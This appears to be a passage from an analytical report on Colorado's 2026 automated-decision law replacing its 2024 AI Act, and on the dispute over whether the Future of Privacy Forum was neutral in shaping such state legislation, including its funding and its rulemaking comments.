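The Future of Privacy Forum adds that deployers cannot use a contract to shift liability to developers. The rule also covers developers, so neither company can use a contract to avoid liability for its own discrimination. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reads the rule the same way. The exception is for a developer that made the required disclosures and whose customer then used the system in a way the developer had not intended.

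### FPF's explanations for the change

FPF's article follows each group of changes with a passage headed "Why the Change". Some of the causes it gives are matters of record: Polis's reservations in 2024, industry complaints about cost, the failed talks and the working group. These explain why Colorado reopened the law. FPF's explanations of particular provisions are mostly inferences, which it usually signals with words like "may" and "likely":

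- The broader definition of a decision and the shorter list of exemptions may reflect pressure from consumer advocates.
- The new terminology may reflect a change of author. Rodriguez had borrowed from privacy law, and FPF says that the governor's office drafted the new text. Rice's chart gives a more mixed picture, in which the bill took most of its content from the working group and Rodriguez added language on correction rights.
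- The limit to hiring was likely a compromise between industry and advocates. This is the weakest of the inferences, because the text may contain no such limit.
- The provisions that let companies use notices under existing federal laws probably answer requests from regulated businesses.

FPF also suggests that the move from prescribed controls to liability is good for startups, which may prefer some legal ambiguity to spending money on compliance. That is plausible, but the article names no startup that took this view. The trade groups' 2024 draft is evidence against it, because the groups wanted certainty that compliance would satisfy the duty of care.

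Rodriguez gave a simpler reason in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, arguing that people refused a job or housing "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". This fits FPF's account of a law focused on transparency, but the Act requires a description of the tool's role, not the reasons for the result.

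The article's most useful argument is that court outcomes "may become less predictable" without prescribed controls that a company can cite as evidence that it acted reasonably. This is partly right, because companies have lost an agreed list of precautions and judges will have to work out what "relative fault" and "intended use" mean.

The 2024 Act's presumption of reasonable care did not apply when an applicant sued for discrimination, and a company can still choose to write an impact assessment to use as evidence in such a suit. The new law may be more predictable in cases the attorney general brings, because it is easier to establish whether an employer sent a notice than whether it took reasonable care.

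### Where the law stands in December 2026

The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 Act. The Future of Privacy Forum connects the suit to criticism that the Act reflected "ideological priorities". The suit continued after Colorado replaced the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that it could still delay the new law, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that the case was ongoing and enforcement was suspended.

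The signed text repeals the 2024 Act only from January 1, 2027, but that law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. Read literally, the text put the 2024 Act in force for the second half of 2026. This probably made little practical difference because, according to Rice's chart, the attorney general had said there would be no enforcement until rulemaking was complete. The IAPP describes the 2024 Act as "never implemented".

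Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the October 26 hearing on the interim draft rules asked for more time and said the rules might conflict with existing laws. Crenshaw wants companies to have at least twelve months after the final rules are published. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

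Federal opposition is another risk, and Lowenstein Sandler's guidance lists federal action among the uncertainties for consumer businesses. In May, FPF said the legislature was unlikely to change the law again soon, partly because Rodriguez was retiring. It also said the attorney general's rules could significantly affect how the law worked. As of November 20, the IAPP still gave January 1, 2027, as the law's start date, the same day California's rules on automated decisions take effect.

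## FPF's claims of neutrality and the dispute over them

FPF has made four separate claims about its position in debates over AI law:

- It was neutral in its work with state lawmakers. In an October press release, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) called itself a "neutral facilitator" of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group.
- It is non-partisan. "FPF is not partisan," its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, wrote in February 2025 in a reply to critics.
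- It is independent. Polonetsky's reply calls FPF "an independent think tank", and on its legislation page the Future of Privacy Forum offers "expert, independent, pragmatic analysis".
- It stays out of fights over particular bills. FPF "typically does not endorse specific legislative proposals or models", according to the questions and answers in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*.

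None of these claims appear in the 2024 brief, the 2026 chart or the 2026 article. The brief has only a disclaimer that it is informational and not legal advice. But FPF describes its legislation team as independent, and that description covers at least the brief and the chart, because members of the team wrote them.

An organisation can be independent and non-partisan and still have opinions, and FPF doesn't hide that it has some. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes FPF as a public voice for "balanced, technology-optimistic policy". In his reply, Polonetsky agrees with Vice President JD Vance that European-style regulation won't work in the United States.

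### How the working group operated

FPF convened the working group in 2023, and by October 2024 it had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. A steering committee chaired by Maroney chose the group's topics and agenda. The committee's ten legislators, seven Democrats and three Republicans, included Rodriguez, the 2024 Act's sponsor. An official from California's privacy regulator also sat on the committee. The committee's membership list dates from five months after Polis signed the Act, so it doesn't show what position Rodriguez held in the group while drafting the bill.

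Meetings alternated between open sessions with outside speakers and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. Participants could not share details of the discussions with anyone else, including other FPF employees. FPF's members could take part only if the steering committee invited them to speak as experts.

These rules gave lawmakers control of the agenda and limited the access of the companies that fund FPF. But FPF had some influence over what the lawmakers heard. It helped the committee find speakers, and experts who wanted to present sent their work to Tatiana Rice at FPF, which reviewed it and passed it on "as appropriate".

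Rice was also the 2024 brief's lead author and later prepared the chart. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) had already disclosed in its May 2024 announcement that the Act was "informed by" consultations led by Rodriguez and Maroney, including the working group that FPF convened. The brief doesn't mention this, although readers could have used it to judge FPF's analysis.

The group also heard from critics who wanted stronger laws. In January 2025, a speaker from EPIC (2025) urged it to ban algorithmic discrimination, avoid loopholes and let individuals sue. This presentation is hard to reconcile with the idea that FPF admitted only industry's views, though it is little evidence of the overall balance of speakers.

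FPF said the group did not aim to advance specific policies, though individual lawmakers might draft model bills. By December 2024 that distinction had become less clear. In an open letter on the IAPP website, about sixty lawmakers, including Rodriguez and Titone, said they were working together on legislation and would release draft models by early January. They added that a model's release did not imply endorsement by other members. MultiState's *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination* describes a consensus in Maroney's group on the core requirements of the Colorado and Connecticut bills, which members planned to introduce in at least a dozen states.

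Much of the dispute over the phrase "neutral facilitator" is about whether it describes how FPF ran the meetings or what the meetings led to. FPF could have treated every lawmaker in the group fairly and still helped such laws spread by giving their supporters a place to organise.

### The criticism from opponents of the bills

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, challenged Polonetsky on social media on January 24, 2025, about FPF's role in promoting the legislation. Polonetsky answered that FPF was a neutral facilitator, according to a news story excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*. In a March article for R Street, Thierer attacked the working group's "copycat bills" as a mixture of the European Union's AI Act and Biden-era policy, and called Colorado's law "fundamentally flawed". The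 article doesn't name FPF or offer evidence about what it did.

The policy writer Dean W. Ball made a more detailed case against FPF in *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*, a February 2025 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced a bill on algorithmic discrimination, often with identical language. FPF staff had written broadly supportive opinion pieces, and legislators had thanked them in public. Ball conceded that it was impossible to say who had led the effort, but he found it hard to believe that FPF was an "entirely neutral facilitator".

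"Nearly every" looks like an overstatement. Ball's own list of similar bills and Colorado's law together cover the states of only five of the committee's ten legislators, and Thierer's list adds a sixth, New York. Shared wording is also weak evidence about FPF, since legislators often copy each other's bills and Colorado openly modelled its law on Connecticut's. The supportive opinion pieces are better evidence, because FPF's staff chose to write them.

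Senator Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the criticism in a letter to Polonetsky on April 7, 2025. He argued that FPF's calling itself a mediator "doesn't mean it lacks a point of view", and cited its comments to federal agencies and on Connecticut's bill. In a footnote, he listed the Colorado AI Act among "state AI laws developed with FPF's assistance".

The footnote gives no source for that claim, and two of its three examples were not laws. Virginia's governor had vetoed one two weeks earlier, and the sponsor of the Texas bill had already replaced it with a much weaker version. The claim about Colorado is true in a loose sense, since FPF said the group it convened had informed the Act. The letter contains no evidence that FPF helped write the text, if that is what Cruz meant. Polonetsky had denied in February that FPF played any role in the Texas bill, but the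 statement contains no similar denial about Colorado.

### FPF's reply and its funding

In February 2025, the investor Joe Lonsdale wrote in an opinion piece for Fox News (2025) that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to FPF over three fiscal years. He also accused non-profits like FPF of being "busy drafting state bills" that mirrored Biden's agenda, and named Colorado as one of the states where he said the bills' sponsors had connections to FPF.

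Polonetsky's reply of February 25, which is probably in part an answer to Lonsdale, made three points about the group and its funding:

- Lawmakers drove the group's agenda and discussions.
- Over 90% of FPF's funding came from the private sector.
- FPF had neither sought nor received grants for the multistate group or any other work on state legislation. Its government grants supported training on cross-border data flows and work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data while protecting it.

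Polonetsky announced in the same statement that FPF would stop supporting the group, to keep "misperceptions" about it from spreading to the rest of FPF's work.

The annual report is consistent with Polonetsky's account of the grants. It describes support from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy for a research network on privacy-preserving data sharing. But it doesn't give revenue, so it doesn't confirm the 90% figure.

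Cruz nevertheless asked whether the federal money had influenced FPF's state work. In his letter, he pointed out that FPF had retitled its February 2024 press release about the grants, removing a reference to Biden's executive order on AI. He requested a list of FPF's registered lobbyists, the names of staff who had worked with the group, and records of meetings and changed web pages, all by April 21. The Senate Commerce Committee's accompanying press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, turned his question about state advocacy into a statement of fact. FPF's retitling shows that it changed how it described the grants once the politics had changed, but not that the grants paid for work on state bills. FPF does not appear to have published an answer to Cruz.

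Polonetsky's 90% figure is evidence against dependence on government, but it raises questions about dependence on industry. FPF has more than 220 member organisations and calls itself "membership-focused". Maroney, who chaired the working group, also sat on the founding leadership council of FPF's Center for AI with academics, regulators and employees of Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Workday. The rules on the working group's meetings did not cover this connection to FPF's corporate supporters.

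Workday is the most awkward case for FPF's claim of neutrality. It sells hiring software, had worked with FPF on a guide to AI in hiring, and endorsed the working group's efforts while facing a lawsuit over alleged discrimination. The endorsement shows that at least one company with a direct interest liked the group's approach, but not that industry dictated FPF's views, and technology trade groups in Colorado wanted to cut the Act back. Ball, who wrote that nearly all the big technology companies fund the group, did not claim that they supported the bills.

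In the news story, consumer groups also criticized the bills, but they objected to the rubber-stamping loophole, not to who paid FPF.

### How even-handed the Colorado documents are

The 2024 brief reports objections from both sides to several disputed provisions. For example, Rice and colleagues note that industry thought the Act's overlap with civil rights law created uncertainty, while civil society advocates feared it might weaken existing rights. Keir Lamont, who co-wrote the brief, likewise compared the two coalitions' proposals for amending the Act, including its duty of care, without backing either in a December 2024 newsletter, The Patchwork Dispatch's *State Privacy & AI News*.

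FPF's wording is not always neutral. In a sentence about civil rights experts, the brief calls the Act "a step in the right direction", but it is unclear whether that is the experts' opinion or FPF's. FPF was more positive in its May 2024 announcement, where it credited stakeholders' amendments with helping to craft a framework that could support "both functionality and consumer protection".

Two years later, the Future of Privacy Forum described the replacement law in similarly favourable terms. Its article calls the cuts to disclosures and consumer rights "streamlining", a description that rejected applicants who can no longer learn the principal reasons for a decision might dispute. FPF seems more inclined to present whatever Colorado has just enacted as a reasonable compromise than to favour one side.

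The article mentions the groups that still supported the 2024 Act, but its explanation of the move from required precautions to liability covers only the preferences of well-resourced firms and startups. It leaves out the people subject to these decisions, who also have an interest in whether a company must look for bias beforehand or they must sue afterwards.

Rice wrote the chart's "key takeaways" explicitly for FPF members, which helps explain the chart's focus on which systems the law applies to, which duties disappear and who is liable. "Pares down" and "narrows" are judgements, but they describe the direction of a change without implying approval. The chart doesn't cover whether the remaining rights would be enough to help someone challenge a decision.

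Companies need to know their real obligations, so writing for members doesn't necessarily make FPF's analysis lenient. Most of the chart's legal errors understate what companies have to do, and a member that relied on them could break the law, so the errors look more like the result of haste than a favour to industry. They can still mislead other readers, because FPF also published the chart with its article.

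The brief, FPF's 2025 surveys, the chart and the article don't endorse SB 318, SB 4, the delay or the 2026 Act. FPF's published analyses of specific Colorado bills are therefore consistent with its claim that it doesn't usually take sides.

### The July 2026 comments

FPF was more direct once the state began work on rules. In its July 13 letter to Weiser, it repeatedly tells the Department of Law what it "should" do. This doesn't contradict FPF's policy on bills, because the legislature had already passed the law. But the recommendations would change who is covered and what companies must disclose. FPF notes that the letter doesn't necessarily reflect the views of its members or advisory board.

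Its main request is to align the 2026 Act with the Colorado Privacy Act, a 2021 law that lets people opt out of some automated profiling. Many companies will have to comply with both. FPF argues that differing definitions would make them analyse the same system twice and could leave a person with rights under one law but not the other.

The most consequential suggestion concerns how much influence a system must have on a decision. FPF calls the "materially influence" test "untested" and asks the state to consider one of two replacements:

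- The Privacy Act's standard, which covers profiling "in furtherance of" a decision with legal or similarly significant effects.
- California's standard, which covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside it if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

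These two tests could have opposite effects. "In furtherance of" is loose and might cover a tool that contributes only a little to a decision, although the Privacy Act gives no right to opt out when a person is meaningfully involved. California's test would exclude many tools that the 2026 Act covers. If a recruiter properly reviewed a tool's ranking of applicants, the law could stop covering the tool, and the applicants would then lose their rights to notice, correction and human review. California's test is close to the "controlling factor" threshold that civil rights groups had opposed since 2024.

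FPF's case for California's standard is also weaker than it appears. In the letter, FPF offers the standard as an example of a "tested threshold", but California's rules on automated decisions, like Colorado's law, have not yet taken effect. And the 2026 Act defines "materially influence" to include ranking and scoring, so a rule excluding most such uses would be open to challenge.

FPF asked for more disclosure from developers than the 2026 Act clearly requires. It suggested that the state explore reading "known risks" to include the information deployers need under the Privacy Act and anti-discrimination law. In FPF's example, the developer of software that scores university applicants would have to disclose the general criteria or logic behind the scores and the results of any tests for disparate impact by race, sex or age. That would restore some of the information about bias testing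 that lawmakers had removed. The change would burden developers, help the businesses that buy their software, and probably help applicants too.

FPF also retreated from its May view that the law covers only hiring. In July, it wrote that software used to choose which employees to dismiss "arguably" relates to the terms of employment, and asked the state to clarify the point with examples.

The letter's other requests on the 2026 Act mostly concern consistency. For instance, people can correct their data at any time under the Privacy Act but only after an adverse decision under the new law, and FPF wants a single process for both. In comments filed the same day, EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay focused instead on asking the state to close loopholes in the legislation. FPF's preference for compatible rules doesn't consistently favour business, but FPF does treat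 the cost of complying with two laws as a central problem.

The state published its draft rules on August 11, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), which also notes that Colorado's law covers some data that California's rules exempt. Adopting California's threshold would therefore not have made the two states' requirements the same. The Colorado Department of Law based its two possible standards for "materially influence" on the Act's wording, Colorado interpretations of "de minimis" and the comments it had received, according to its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).
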